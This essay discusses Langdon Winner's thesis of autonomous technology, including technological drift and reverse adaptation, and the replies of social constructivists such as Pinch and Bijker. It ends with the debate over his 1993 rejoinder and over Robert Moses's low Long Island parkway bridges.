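# Langdon Winner's autonomous technology thesis: its critics, his 1993 reply, and the comparison with AI agents

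## What Winner meant by autonomous technology

In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) applied the title phrase to all claims that technology has somehow escaped human control. He collected such claims from novelists, physicists, economists and politicians, and asked what experiences lay behind them and how much truth they held. Winner had studied political theory at Berkeley during the student protests of the 1960s, and he traced his interest in the question to a speech Mario Savio gave on campus in December 1964. Savio likened the university to a machine that had become odious and told the crowd to put their bodies on its gears.

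Many people who made such claims were otherwise known for their good sense. The quantum physicist Werner Heisenberg concluded that the spread of technical civilisation had gone far beyond human control. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith warned Americans that they were becoming servants of the machine they had created to serve them. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for Nazi crimes. Winner rejects the excuse, but he finds it telling that Speer's audience in Europe and America accepted it so willingly. He grants that the idea of runaway technology is, at least on the surface, "patently bizarre", and he wants to know why intelligent people hold it anyway. He also grants that his approach is one-sided. Seymour Melman, a critic of Pentagon spending, had objected that men may be captives, but only of other men. Winner replies that this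 makes a great deal of sense, but that the more obvious ways of talking about politics leave out some significant questions.

Winner took the idea of autonomous technology most directly from Jacques Ellul, the French sociologist who wrote *The Technological Society*. Ellul's central concept, *la technique*, covers every rational method in every field of human activity, including propaganda and office procedure as well as machinery. Ellul meant literally that technique is autonomous, or self-governing. He held that it obeys its own laws and that human autonomy cannot survive beside it. Winner starts from Ellul's book but calls its formulations idiosyncratic and often flawed. He also rejects a conclusion common among the writers he draws on, that advanced technology must end in rule by an all-powerful central state. He keeps the breadth of Ellul's concept, using "technology" to include apparatus,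 techniques and many forms of organisation, so that an army counts as technology just as a rifle does.

### Three beliefs about tools

According to Winner, the idea of autonomous technology is plausible because three common-sense beliefs have become doubtful. These are that people know best what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that technology is neutral, a means whose benefit or harm depends on the user.

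Specialisation has weakened the belief about knowledge, because each person understands only a small part of the technology around them and most people are helpless when something breaks. The belief about control is also weaker. Motorways and weapons programmes seem to grow by their own momentum, and engineers have had to add another layer of technology, called "command and control", just to coordinate the networks they already had. The belief about neutrality is doubtful because a technology promotes some ends and shuts out others. Nobody would maintain, for example, that industrial machinery was neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society. Tools also do not always serve the ends of the people who hold them. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during much of the Vietnam war, found that his huge technical systems could not do the basic tasks he had them for. Winner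 holds that the three beliefs now need severe qualification rather than rejection, and the mechanisms he describes in the rest of the book explain why.

### Technological drift

Technological drift is Winner's term for many separate innovations combining into results that nobody chose. People develop each technology for a narrow purpose, but the technologies interact in ways that none of them foresaw. Except in cases of extreme danger, hardly any institution can regulate the combined effect. By the time the people affected notice the change, it has usually taken hold, and they can do little more than ask for compensation. Winner calls the resulting politics "barndoor closure", after shutting the barn door once the horses have gone. He sees here a serious difficulty for the pluralist theory of American politics, in which citizens perceive their interests, organise around them and bargain,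 because people cannot organise against a harm they have not yet noticed.

Shortly before introducing the term, Winner describes a case that shows the pattern. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto studied the Skolt Sámi of Sevettijärvi, in northern Finland, after snowmobiles arrived there in the 1960s. A schoolteacher brought in the first one for fishing trips. Reindeer herders then adopted the machines, which let them carry out the annual roundup in a single operation. They no longer needed to spend the winter close to their animals, and tame reindeer went wild. The herds also shrank, possibly because the chase strained pregnant females. Many families had to sell their stock to buy and run snowmobiles, and eventually left herding. A highly egalitarian society became hierarchical very quickly. The Skolts had deliberately chosen a faster way to herd reindeer, but they had not chosen the other changes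 that followed.

Winner quotes Solon of Athens and Hannah Arendt to acknowledge that actions have always had consequences people did not intend. Yet he thinks that people could have foreseen and avoided many of the bad surprises of modern technology. It was easy to predict, for example, that cities would grow louder. In his account, officials let it happen because modern societies expect every new technology to do more than its makers plan, and welcome the surplus as progress. Since hardly anyone tried to prevent them, he describes unintended consequences as "not not intended". He calls this a voluntary determinism. It differs from the ordinary determinism that critics would attribute to theories of this family, because drift has no fixed destination and no law of history drives it.

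### Reverse adaptation

Drift produces results nobody aimed at, whereas reverse adaptation changes the aims themselves. Winner defines it as the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means. On the usual view of tools, by contrast, a person chooses an instrument to serve an end and judges the result by that original end. Mars Hill Audio, introducing an extract from the book, notes that Ellul and the American sociologist Robert K. Merton had observed much the same phenomenon. School testing is an example of reverse adaptation, because the aim of educating a student narrowed towards what a computer could score. The computer could score only the pencil marks on an answer sheet, and American high-school students spent much of their last year practising for exams of this type. An official of the testing organisation reported teachers as saying that schools would not value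 writing if the tests did not require it.

Winner's argument concerns large technical systems, in which people, machines and organisations operate as one working whole. The parts of such a system depend on one another, and the whole depends on outside suppliers, customers and governments. Any of these can disrupt the work if the managers do not control them, so the managers plan, which on this scale means bringing outside conditions under their control. Eventually the system's purpose also becomes uncertain, because the public may come to want something different or nothing further. The managers then have a good operational reason to manage the purpose too. Winner often writes as though "the system" decided all this, but he specifies that the word stands for large aggregates with human beings present in them, acting and thinking.

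He distinguishes five patterns:

- Managers control the market that was supposed to discipline them. Following Galbraith, Winner mentions buying up suppliers and outlets, using sheer size to dictate prices, and signing long contracts, preferably with the state.
- They steer the politicians and agencies that regulate them, as American railways, oil companies and public utilities had done with success.
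- They seek a new mission when the old one is complete.
- They create the needs that they serve, chiefly through advertising. Winner refuses to call such needs false, since the people who have them really do have them. His point is that a need is not autonomous if it arose in large part because a supplier required it.
- They find a crisis to justify growth. It may be a threat, like the weapons "gap" that the Department of Defense could always discover when Congress lost interest in new hardware, or it may be a shortage. Power companies spent millions advertising luxury appliances while they warned the public of an energy crisis.

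NASA is Winner's example of the search for a mission. On the usual view of tools, once NASA had flown men to the moon, the country would have retired it or found it another function. NASA instead proposed a space shuttle, a new type of aircraft, expeditions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies in space. These projects had little in common, but Winner observes that the fundamental argument for them was always that the country must not let the great organisation of people, technique and equipment fall apart. The means had become the reason for the end. Similar reasoning kept military aircraft in production. Los Angeles, Seattle and Houston needed the aerospace companies, and the companies needed contracts, so the nation needed the aircraft. Winner hypothesises that if people consider a system important to society, and it needs a new purpose to survive, they will support that purpose whatever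 its objective value.

A sceptic could reply that all this is only lobbying, and the objection has some force for the NASA case taken alone. Winner, however, thinks that a change of owners would not remove the problem, and he uses the Russian revolution as his example. Lenin expected the workers to take over the capitalists' factories and administrative apparatus and then abolish hierarchy and the division of labour. Winner answers that nobody can abolish the division of labour and keep the productivity of modern technical systems, and he holds that the history of the century confirms this. The revolutionaries kept the apparatus, and meeting its requirements distorted their goals.

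Winner writes that the patterns are not universal and that the expected order of ends and means also occurs. At this point he argues only that the reversal departs from how people normally expect tools to work, not that it is inherently wrong, though in his last chapter he calls the resulting politics largely a set of pathologies. He outlines a test that would establish how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending fits each model, but leaves it for others to carry out. His examples are telling, but readers can't judge from them how common the patterns are.

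### The loss of agency

In his chapter on complexity, Winner doubts that anyone sees the whole system clearly enough to correct either drift or reverse adaptation. Specialists know their own parts and take the rest on trust. Electronics make this worse, because computers now handle, out of sight, connections that a person once had to attend to at every step. The political scientist Charles Lindblom had argued that nobody needs an overview, because mutual adjustment will keep the whole in order if many agencies each guard their own interest and policy changes in small steps. Winner objects that this is Adam Smith's invisible hand again, and that the modern city suggests a second, mischievous hand at work beside the first. Lindblom's theory gives no assurance about which will prevail.

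Winner's main illustration of lost control is the German mobilisation of 1 August 1914, which he takes from the historian Barbara Tuchman. Kaiser Wilhelm ordered a general mobilisation, which started the Schlieffen plan. The army had been preparing this plan for a two-front war since 1892, and it began with a swift attack in the west. A single army corps, out of forty, needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and as many again for its supplies. The timetable even specified how many train axles would cross a given bridge within a given time. Later that day the Kaiser heard from his ambassador in London that Britain might keep France neutral, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the westward advance. Moltke answered that this was impossible, because the arrangements had taken a year of intricate labour and improvising new ones would turn the army into a disorganised mob.

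Winner adds that, according to evidence in Tuchman, the army could in fact have halted the plan. This changes what the example proves, because it means the railways did not make the invasion of Belgium unavoidable. The Kaiser knew how to start the mobilisation but did not know enough to contradict the general who told him that nobody could stop it, so some of his control passed to his staff. Winner's thesis survives as a weaker claim about knowledge, that a person in formal command of a complex system has little control over it if they cannot tell which of its limits are real. He concedes that such episodes are fairly rare and that people can usually solve the problem in principle. He finds little comfort in that where nuclear weapons are concerned, because people may not survive even one unnoticed lapse.

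In 1966 analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses concluded that American bombing had had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South. Military intelligence had carefully counted the bridges and railway lines destroyed, but had not specifically addressed how these losses affected the enemy's ability and will to continue. People in a large organisation can lose sight of who is responsible, just as they can lose sight of what their work achieves. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, pleaded that he was a small cog. Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers argued much the same after the massacre at My Lai, and his superiors pleaded that they had been too far away to know. Winner accepts none of these excuses, and he complains that large organisations produce them in quantity, both for people close to the act and for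 people far from it.

### Machines without a will

In all of these mechanisms, people still make decisions at every step, and the machines need no desires of their own. Winner questions how far those decisions still determine the outcome. He describes a crisis of steering in which the relation between car and driver has become problematic, but he says outright that this does not mean the car "literally drives itself".

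Winner gives much space to stories about living machines, but he reads them as symbols. In Nathaniel Hawthorne's "The Artist of the Beautiful", an inventor builds a mechanical butterfly and explains that it may be said to possess life because it has absorbed his own being. In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, engineers record the movements of a machinist, Rudy Hertz, so that a computer can take over his job. Hertz later watches the keys of a player piano move by themselves and says that one can almost see a ghost sitting there. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people living underground waste away while their Machine does everything for them. In each story, the life in the device is human life that people have transferred into something they made and then encounter as something alien. Winner writes that it is the mistake of "vulgar science fiction films" to suppose that this life arose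 by spontaneous generation.

Winner finds the same thought in Karl Marx, for whom the worker puts his life into the product and then confronts it as a hostile power. But Marx always saw a capitalist in control of the machinery. Ellul and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse came to believe that the master was no longer necessary, because any group in charge would have to make much the same choices. Winner writes that the privileged have "a comfortable seat for the ride". Ellul goes further and writes of technique almost as though it had a soul, which Winner does not accept. He proposes to treat autonomous technology, in Ellul's grandest sense, the way people who do not believe in souls may still treat the word "soul", as a stand-in for something about human beings that nobody yet understands. Autonomous technology would then stand for what people experience in complex systems but cannot explain.

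Winner gives no single answer to whether technology is out of control. Early in the book he says that a reasonable reply must refer to specific claims, some of which are more substantial than others. Later he is less reserved. He writes that human beings are always at the control panel in principle, but that the principle has grown hollow, and that at times the faith that man controls technology looks like the irrational belief. Still, he does not think technology is a monstrosity or an evil in itself. He compares it to the creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, which does harm because its maker neglects it. In the novel, though not in the films, Frankenstein runs away from the creature on the night it comes to life. Winner calls the prevailing attitude somnambulism, a term he expressly prefers to determinism. He ends by proposing that people temporarily take selected systems apart to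 learn how they have come to depend on them, which would make little sense if he thought control was lost for good.

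## The objection that people shape technology

Critics objected to theories of runaway technology well before the sociologists did, and Winner quotes two of them. George Kateb, a political theorist, scoffed at the idea that machines would develop a will of their own and make servants of their makers. Seymour Melman said that men may be captives "but only of other men", and his objection is harder to dismiss because it was practical. He thought it self-defeating to picture people in the grip of their weapons, because a person who blames a Frankenstein weapons system has nobody to oppose. Anyone who wants to change military policy has to identify the top decision-makers and learn how they keep control.

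### The master behind the machine

Marx had already given this objection a theoretical basis. He called factory machinery a mechanical monster but insisted that if the product of labour confronts the worker as an alien power, it must belong to some other man. The factory had a master "in whose brain the machinery and his monopoly of it are inseparably united". On this view, technology remains under the control of a small class, and everyone else experiences that control as a force without an owner.

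Winner answers that the human master may be unnecessary. In 1835 Edgar Allan Poe went to see a famous mechanical chess player and correctly worked out that there was a man inside. His best evidence was that the machine sometimes lost, which he thought a true machine would never do. Winner remarks that if Poe investigated today, he would probably find nobody in the box, since a human being would only get in the way. Late in the book, Winner argues that people in power, whatever their class, have to keep electricity, transport and other essential services going, because the alternatives run from bad service to social chaos. He concludes that whoever holds power will take approximately the same steps to maintain and enlarge these systems. He offers this argument as a supplement to theories of class conflict and interest groups.

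Winner's main evidence is the Russian revolution, after which the new owners kept the old apparatus. But he also attributes this to war, economic crisis and the personalities of the leaders, among other causes, and says it would be absurd to credit technology alone. One revolution therefore cannot establish that any rulers would have had to do the same.

The answer also leaves out the design stage. Even if whoever runs a power network must meet its requirements, somebody designed the network, and designers with other interests might have built one with different requirements. In the 1980s sociologists moved the objection to this stage and looked for the people who had shaped a machine before it was finished.

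### How SCOT explains a technology

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) proposed studying machines the way sociologists had begun to study scientific knowledge. Their approach, which became known as the social construction of technology, or SCOT, adopts David Bloor's rule of symmetry, that sociologists of science should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. For example, physicists accepted X-rays and rejected N-rays, a supposed radiation that does not exist. Under Bloor's rule, a sociologist may not say that physicists believed in X-rays because X-rays are real, and then look for social causes only where somebody was wrong. Applied to technology, the rule means that a researcher may not explain a machine's success by saying that it worked, because the fact that it worked also needs explaining.

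Klein and Kleinman (2002) explain in *The Social Construction of Technology* that a researcher doing this kind of study begins by identifying the relevant social groups, each made up of people who share a meaning for the artifact. Bijker recommends finding these groups by "rolling a snowball", which means asking a few participants who else mattered and then following up their answers.

The researcher then shows that the groups understood the same artifact differently, which Pinch and Bijker call interpretive flexibility. Beyond putting one machine to several uses, the groups disagree about what the problem is, so they also disagree about what would solve it and whether the machine works at all. More than one design could therefore have won.

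Closure is the end of the dispute. It can happen rhetorically, when someone declares the problem solved and the groups accept this, or by redefinition, when people adopt the artifact as the solution to a different problem. After closure, nobody asks why the artifact has the form it has, and it becomes a black box.

### The bicycle

Pinch and Bijker illustrate this with the bicycle. The high-wheeler of the 1870s, also called the penny-farthing, had its pedals on the front wheel and no gears, so a larger wheel meant a faster machine. Makers enlarged the wheel for speed, and riders often tipped over, according to IMechE's *Revolutions that freed the masses*. High-wheelers suited daring, athletic men, but a woman who rode one risked damaging her reputation as well as falling. Guroff (2016) writes in *The Mechanical Horse* that the public saw such women as acrobats, hussies or freaks, and that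 one woman reported that a female performer of the early 1880s had struck people as "a sort of semi-monster".

Since the groups saw different machines, they wanted different changes. The big wheel that racing cyclists valued was a problem for people afraid of falling. Manufacturers also wanted something safer, because high-wheelers sold mainly to a small market of fit young men. They sold tricycles, which first brought women onto the road as cyclists, and later the safety bicycle, which had two low wheels and a chain driving the rear one.

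The air tyre had a similar history. Solid tyres on bad Victorian roads shook the rider, and several inventors tried to reduce the shaking. Rooney, in *Good vibrations*, describes the Whippet of 1885, a bicycle with a sprung frame, whose makers advertised that it alone insulated the rider completely from vibration. John Dunlop introduced the air tyre three years later to solve the same problem. UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university teaching notes on the case, records that few people liked it. It was ugly and difficult to engineer, and sport cyclists were not concerned about vibration. They accepted it when they found that it made them faster. In 1890 R. J. Mecredy won every British championship for safety bicycles on air tyres. The dispute therefore closed by redefinition, because people accepted a device against vibration as a device for speed. After 1898 people took it for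 granted that a bicycle had air tyres and a diamond-shaped frame.

This history is strong evidence that engineering could have produced something other than the modern bicycle. A historian who starts from the modern bicycle will tend to treat earlier designs as steps towards it, and will miss the people for whom the high-wheeler was already a success.

The case gives less support to symmetry. The racing cyclists changed their minds because air tyres won races, and it is hard to explain those wins without saying that the tyres really were faster. Pinch and Bijker could reply that speed changed the cyclists' minds only because an influential group cared about speed. That seems right, but it still makes the tyre's physical properties one of several causes, and strict symmetry would exclude them from the explanation.

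The result also depends on which groups the researcher counts. Klein and Kleinman compare two versions of the bicycle study and find that the earlier one explains the design mainly by the contrasting visions of two groups of potential customers. By 1995 Bijker had given manufacturers a larger role and added Parliament, advertising and ideas about how women should behave. Klein and Kleinman ask whether including more necessarily improves the explanation, and point out that participants may never mention a group that was shut out from the start.

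### Three kinds of constructivism

Some researchers who study how people shape technology do not accept such a strict form of symmetry. Philip Brey (1997) distinguishes three approaches in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*. They differ most in what their proponents think a machine can do.

Strong constructivists, among whom Brey places Pinch and Bijker, attribute no properties or effects to a technology in itself. If an artifact appears to change society, they look for the change in how groups think and act. Bijker, for example, found that once the groups involved with fluorescent lighting had settled on a high-intensity daylight lamp, they had to adopt new theories, goals and practices. He attributes this social impact to the lamp they had agreed on, not to anything intrinsic to fluorescent light.

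Milder constructivists, who often speak of the "social shaping" of technology, keep the ordinary distinction between social and technical causes. They accept that machines have effects, though these depend on the setting, and their approach allows for effects that nobody intended. Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman included an essay by Winner on the politics of artifacts in their well-known 1985 collection of such work. That alone makes it difficult to treat Winner and the constructivists as opposed camps.

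Actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law developed, extends symmetry from beliefs to things. Its followers explain a technology by the network that holds it in place, and they give people, devices and natural forces the same kind of role. A device can count as an actor, and like a human actor it can do things that others did not foresee. Latour and Madeleine Akrich use "script" to mean the expectations about users that designers build into an artifact. A high-wheeler would have a script for a tall and fearless rider. Actor-network theorists are more willing than Winner to call a machine an actor, but they don't mean that it has a mind, and they would look for its powers in the whole network rather than in the machine alone.

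Therefore, only strong constructivism directly conflicts with Winner's claim that large technical systems impose requirements on the people who run them. A mild constructivist could accept that claim and ask who built those requirements into the systems.

### The charge of determinism

Brey reports a more specific accusation against Winner. The critics say that many philosophical studies of technology, including Ellul's book and Winner's *Autonomous Technology*, presuppose a determinist account of technological change, and that empirical research has shown this account to be inadequate. Brey supports this with a remark by Pinch and Bijker that philosophers need "more realistic models of both science and technology". In their 1984 paper, however, Pinch and Bijker are criticizing a different view, that science discovers truth and technology applies it. The accusation therefore has to be supported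 from Winner's own text.

Winner discusses determinism at length and writes that its strongest form combines two hypotheses: that a society's technology is the fundamental condition affecting every pattern of its life, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. He finds very few thinkers willing to say this outright. One is the anthropologist Leslie White, who pictured culture as three layers with technology at the bottom. Winner grants the standard objections that nobody can isolate one factor as the primary cause of social change and that societies also shape their technologies. Japanese tools, for example, reflect Japanese traditions and differ from Italian or American tools for the same job. He made this point seven years before Pinch and Bijker published their paper. He also faults Ellul for describing invention as a straightforward rational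 accumulation, when historians had found conflict and sharp changes of direction.

Winner still thinks determinism is worth discussing, because railways, electrification and mass communications plainly shaped modern life. He keeps only the modest claim that each generation inherits technologies it did not choose and has to live within the conditions they set. He suggests that "drift" may be a better word than "determinism" for how those conditions then change.

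Winner's test case is the Skolt Sámi, whose society became unequal after they took up the snowmobile. Pertti Pelto, who studied them, concluded that neither "techno-economic determinism" nor "cultural causation" could explain what had happened, partly because individual physique and temperament affected how well people coped. Winner takes from the study a distinction between choosing a technology and adapting to the conditions it brings. A family that gave up herding for wage work was deciding how to adapt to conditions nobody had chosen.

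A SCOT researcher could describe the first part of this story well. The schoolteacher who brought in the first snowmobile saw it as a vehicle for fishing trips, while the herders saw it as a way to speed up the roundup, a clear case of interpretive flexibility. But the machine reached the Skolts as a finished product, and the most serious consequences came after they had agreed on what it was for. The bicycle study more or less ends at closure, whereas Winner is mostly interested in what happens afterwards. Bijker later came close to Winner's view. In a 1995 passage that Brey quotes, he allows that after closure an artifact can become so fixed in a network of practices, theories and institutions that, "naively spoken", it determines social development. He adds "naively spoken" because people constructed the artifact in the first place, which Winner never denied.

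The accusation is stronger against what Winner writes about invention. He sympathetically discusses the anthropologist A. L. Kroeber, who had noticed that two or more people often made the same discovery independently at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both arrived at the telephone in 1876, and Kroeber thought that if they had not, somebody else would have within a year or two. Winner says that no outcome is absolutely inevitable, but he also calls it futile to look for any school of thought that offers an alternative to the onward movement of research. The bicycle, however, shows that having several inventors ready to make a device does not decide which version will win or who will accept it.

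### Claims that Winner did not test

Winner comes closest to determinism in his claims about large technical systems, which he never tested. He hypothesizes that reverse adaptation will become increasingly important as such systems come to dominate more of social life. Testing a claim about a trend requires evidence from at least two periods. Winner chose not to carry out even the test of budgets and spending that he had outlined, and his introduction helps to explain why. He thinks that people lack bearings more than facts, and he calls much quantitative research on technology "a triumph of instrumentation". That is a fair position for someone working out a concept, but it leaves him with no answer to a critic who thinks reverse adaptation is rare. The constructivists cannot answer that critic either. By 1997 they had published hundreds of articles, but these were mostly case studies, which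 can show that something is possible but not how common it is.

A related weakness is that Winner writes about systems as if they had intentions. He says that a system "may decide" to control its own ends, or that it sets about creating new worlds to conquer. His systems include people, and in defending Ellul he points out that social scientists write about "society" and "bureaucracy" in much the same way. This is harmless where a writer could name the people instead without losing anything, as Winner can with the reindeer herders. In the NASA case, though, writing that the system sought a new mission leaves out which managers, contractors and members of Congress wanted the space shuttle, and what each of them did to get it. A constructivist would start with those people, and so would Melman.

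One of Winner's own examples fits Melman's view at least as well as his own. While Winner was writing, the public learned that the aircraft company Lockheed had paid millions of dollars in bribes to officials in Japan and the Netherlands to secure sales of its planes. Winner takes the affair as evidence that the needs of large technical systems erode the integrity of public decisions. Melman could answer that particular executives paid particular officials, and that a prosecutor could name them. Winner might still be right that the managers of any aircraft company of that size would have felt the same pressure to secure sales. To show this, he would have had to compare Lockheed with companies whose managers faced that pressure and did not pay bribes.

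## Winner's 1993 reply and the answers to it

Winner answered the constructivists in March 1991, in his presidential address to the Society for Philosophy and Technology. *Science, Technology, & Human Values* published it in 1993 as "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". He credited the constructivists with rigour and with a concern for specifics that philosophers of technology often lacked. He also did not dispute that people shape technology. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", his essay for Baker, Brooks and colleagues' *Modern Technology* (1980), he had already called his own approach a "complement to, rather than a replacement for" theories that explain technology by social forces. But he was disappointed by how little the constructivists looked for once they had opened the black box.

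Brey finds four criticisms in the article: constructivists neglect the consequences of technology, overlook people shut out of the design process, ignore the deeper causes of technical change, and refuse to judge. Winner aimed mainly at strong constructivists, and Brey thinks the charges were mostly accurate when he made them. But he thinks only the charge about deeper causes is a criticism of the constructivists' method. The other three concern the narrowness of their work, and a constructivist can reply that explaining why a design succeeded does not require studying how it later affected people or whether it deserved to succeed.

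### Consequences

A researcher who stops when a design has won will tend to miss its later effects. Winner's 1980 essay describes one example, the mechanical tomato harvester. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s, and breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive it. A history that ended with growers adopting the machine would be a success story. But each harvester cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could justify. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although output rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

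The best answer is that nobody can understand such consequences without studying design. Brey argues that groups settle many of a technology's social effects while still developing it. Winner's own example supports him, since the later addition of electronic sorters changed the harvester's effect on wealth and power in Californian farming. Brey also reports that by 1997 more constructivists were studying consequences. Some traced effects that designers had built in. Others studied how groups came to agree on what the effects were, which answers Winner less well because farmworkers lose their jobs whether or not anyone agrees on the reason.

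### People who were not in the room

Winner objects that a study of the relevant social groups leaves out people who are affected by a technology but had no say in it. It also leaves out the earlier struggles over what would be open to discussion at all. He sees in this approach the pluralist picture of politics that he had criticised in 1977.

Eduardo Aibar, defending SCOT, replied that researchers can include the groups that lost. Each group has what Bijker calls a technological frame, the shared knowledge, goals and practices through which its members understand an artifact. A researcher can describe the frame of an ignored group as well as that of a winning one, but only if the researcher knows the ignored group exists.

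Klein and Kleinman illustrate their point with Bijker's own case of fluorescent lighting. A high-efficiency lamp would have let households buy less electricity, while a high-intensity lamp would keep them buying it. Lamp manufacturers and electric utilities settled on the high-intensity lamp. The manufacturers knew they could not promote any lighting without the utilities' help. Bijker mentions only in passing that nobody informed the public. Klein and Kleinman want researchers to ask who could enter the negotiations, who had the power to exclude others, and what resources each side had.

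Brey seems too lenient on the constructivists here. If the lamp took its form partly because consumers were absent, a study that leaves out their absence does not fully explain the design, the one thing constructivists set out to explain.

### Deeper causes

Winner's remaining charge against constructivist explanation is that studying the groups involved in technical change cannot reveal some of its causes. He means the cultural, intellectual and social origins of people's choices, and any autonomous properties of technology itself. The harvester illustrates the social origins. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the machine's developers did not want to concentrate the industry in fewer hands. Winner instead blames a decades-old pattern of research at public agricultural colleges favouring large agribusiness. Interviewing the engineers and plant breeders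 about their aims would not have revealed this pattern.

Pinch and Bijker had recognised early that their studies needed this wider context, but at first they did little about it. In 1996 Pinch conceded that critics who complained about the neglect of power and social structure "have a point". He attributed the neglect to SCOT's early focus on design and denied that the approach was inherently limited in this way.

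Klein and Kleinman try to supply the missing account of structures, which they define as formal and informal "rules of play" that give some people more resources and opportunities than others before any negotiation begins. One of their examples is the movement against the motor car in rural America. Ronald Kline and Pinch had explained its failure by saying that the advantages of the car became clear to country people. Klein and Kleinman find this explanation strange coming from constructivists, who normally insist that such advantages are open to interpretation. They would ask instead how well organised the movement was and what money and influence the car industry had, though they say most of the empirical research remains to be done.

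Their repair addresses social structure but not autonomous properties. Brey takes these properties to be effects that no group intended or anticipated, and he reports that most constructivists still had trouble accounting for them. Strong constructivists hold that every effect of a technology comes from how groups understand it, so groups should be able to control every effect. Bijker admits a loss of control when he concedes that a settled technology can appear to determine social development, but he still attributes the change to how people think and act. The Skolts' tame reindeer, however, went wild regardless of what anyone thought about snowmobiles. Winner's criticism is hard to answer on this point, but only for strong constructivists.

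### The refusal to judge

The rule of symmetry forbids researchers to take sides, and Winner complains that constructivists seem to disdain taking a moral or political position. Bijker answers that their work is political anyway, because showing citizens that a technology could have been different shows them that they can influence it. But he admits that powerful groups can use the same knowledge, and Brey cites examples collected by Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law. Brey finds no convincing evidence that constructivist studies generally help the weak. He tentatively recommends that researchers who want to do political analysis drop symmetry and side with the less privileged group.

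Mark Elam replied to Winner in the same journal in 1994 with a comment called "Anti Anticonstructivism or Laying the Fears of a Langdon Winner to Rest". The title echoes the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who had attacked the alarm over relativism without declaring himself a relativist. One can likewise reject Winner's alarm over constructivism without becoming a constructivist. Winner published a rejoinder in the same issue, and neither gave up his position. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, quotes Winner as telling him in December 1994 that he was interested in moral issues rather than theories, and that his point was "not explanatory, it is about political choices".

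That remark is awkward for Winner. If he was not offering explanations, he can fairly accuse the constructivists of indifference, but he gives up the charge that they explain technical change badly, which is the one that matters for *Autonomous Technology*.

### The bridges of Long Island

The argument about judgement came to centre on one example. In 1980 Winner wrote that about two hundred overpasses on Long Island were extraordinarily low, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. He said that Robert Moses, who ran much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had ordered them built low to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall. Winner attributed this to Moses's class bias and racial prejudice, and wrote that one consequence was to limit access to Moses's park at Jones Beach for poor and black people, who normally used public transport. He took the story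 from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

In 1991 the sociologist Steve Woolgar objected that Winner had treated one effect of the bridges as definitive. He thought constructivists ought to investigate every account of a technology's effects, including Winner's. Winner saw this as the clearest example of the refusal to judge. Joerges reports that Winner found such games frivolous while technical systems were growing more dangerous. Woolgar's position was also controversial among constructivists. Pinch published an article about "the Woolgar formula" later in 1993, and Woolgar answered Pinch and Winner together.

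Winner has the stronger argument about the bridges' physical effect, since a twelve-foot bus will not fit under a nine-foot bridge however anybody interprets it. But whether stopping the bus keeps poor people off a beach depends on fares, railways, other roads and who owns a car. Winner notes that white car owners were free to use the parkways and that Moses vetoed a railway extension to Jones Beach, but he does not discuss fares or other roads.

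Joerges found that Caro's account of Moses's intention came from two interviews. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses and said that Moses had told him to build the bridges low. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick and inferred the motive. Shapiro is therefore the only witness to the order, and he was recalling events from several decades earlier. Joerges also points out that Long Island had a railway and a dense network of ordinary roads. American parkways excluded buses and lorries in any case, with a single exception near Washington, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Joerges calls Moses a "structural racist" but concludes that the bridges were not a means of discrimination.

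Later evidence supports Joerges about the roads. City Journal cites a summer 1937 timetable with several daily bus services from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach. It also quotes the historian Kenneth Jackson, who had heard from the landscape architect in charge of the bridges that they were low because of cost.

The bridge measurements contradict Joerges's claim that Moses did nothing different from any other parks commissioner in the country. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, had always doubted the story, according to Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked*, and he tested it in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017). He found that twenty original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway were substantially lower than twenty on other parkways of the period, as Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the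 News* recounts. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet.

The evidence therefore makes Moses's intention more plausible than the effect Winner attributed to it. The unusually low bridges fit Shapiro's recollection, but they also fit an attempt to save money. As long as the law kept buses off the parkways and buses could use other roads, the bridges could not have kept many people from the beach. Fares probably excluded more. In 1951 Moses reported that an 80-cent one-way fare was driving low-income families to the overcrowded beach at Coney Island.

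Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied to Joerges that the story was an urban legend, which nobody could ever settle. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, answered that he had not claimed to give a definitive version or to rest his case on Moses's intentions. He added that he had deliberately chosen revisionist sources to argue against theories of control, which is a good reason to check his history as carefully as Caro's. Campanella measured the bridges, and his result counted against one side, so evidence can settle parts of the dispute, though Woolgar and Cooper are right that Moses's motive may remain uncertain.

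Even if Winner were entirely right about the bridges, that would do little to support his 1977 thesis. If Caro was right, a powerful official had engineers build the bridges to get a result he wanted, which fits Melman's view of technology. Winner wrote that the bridges seemed "almost conspiratorial" and that many of the most important cases involve no such intention. For example, American buses and buildings had shut out disabled people mostly through long neglect.

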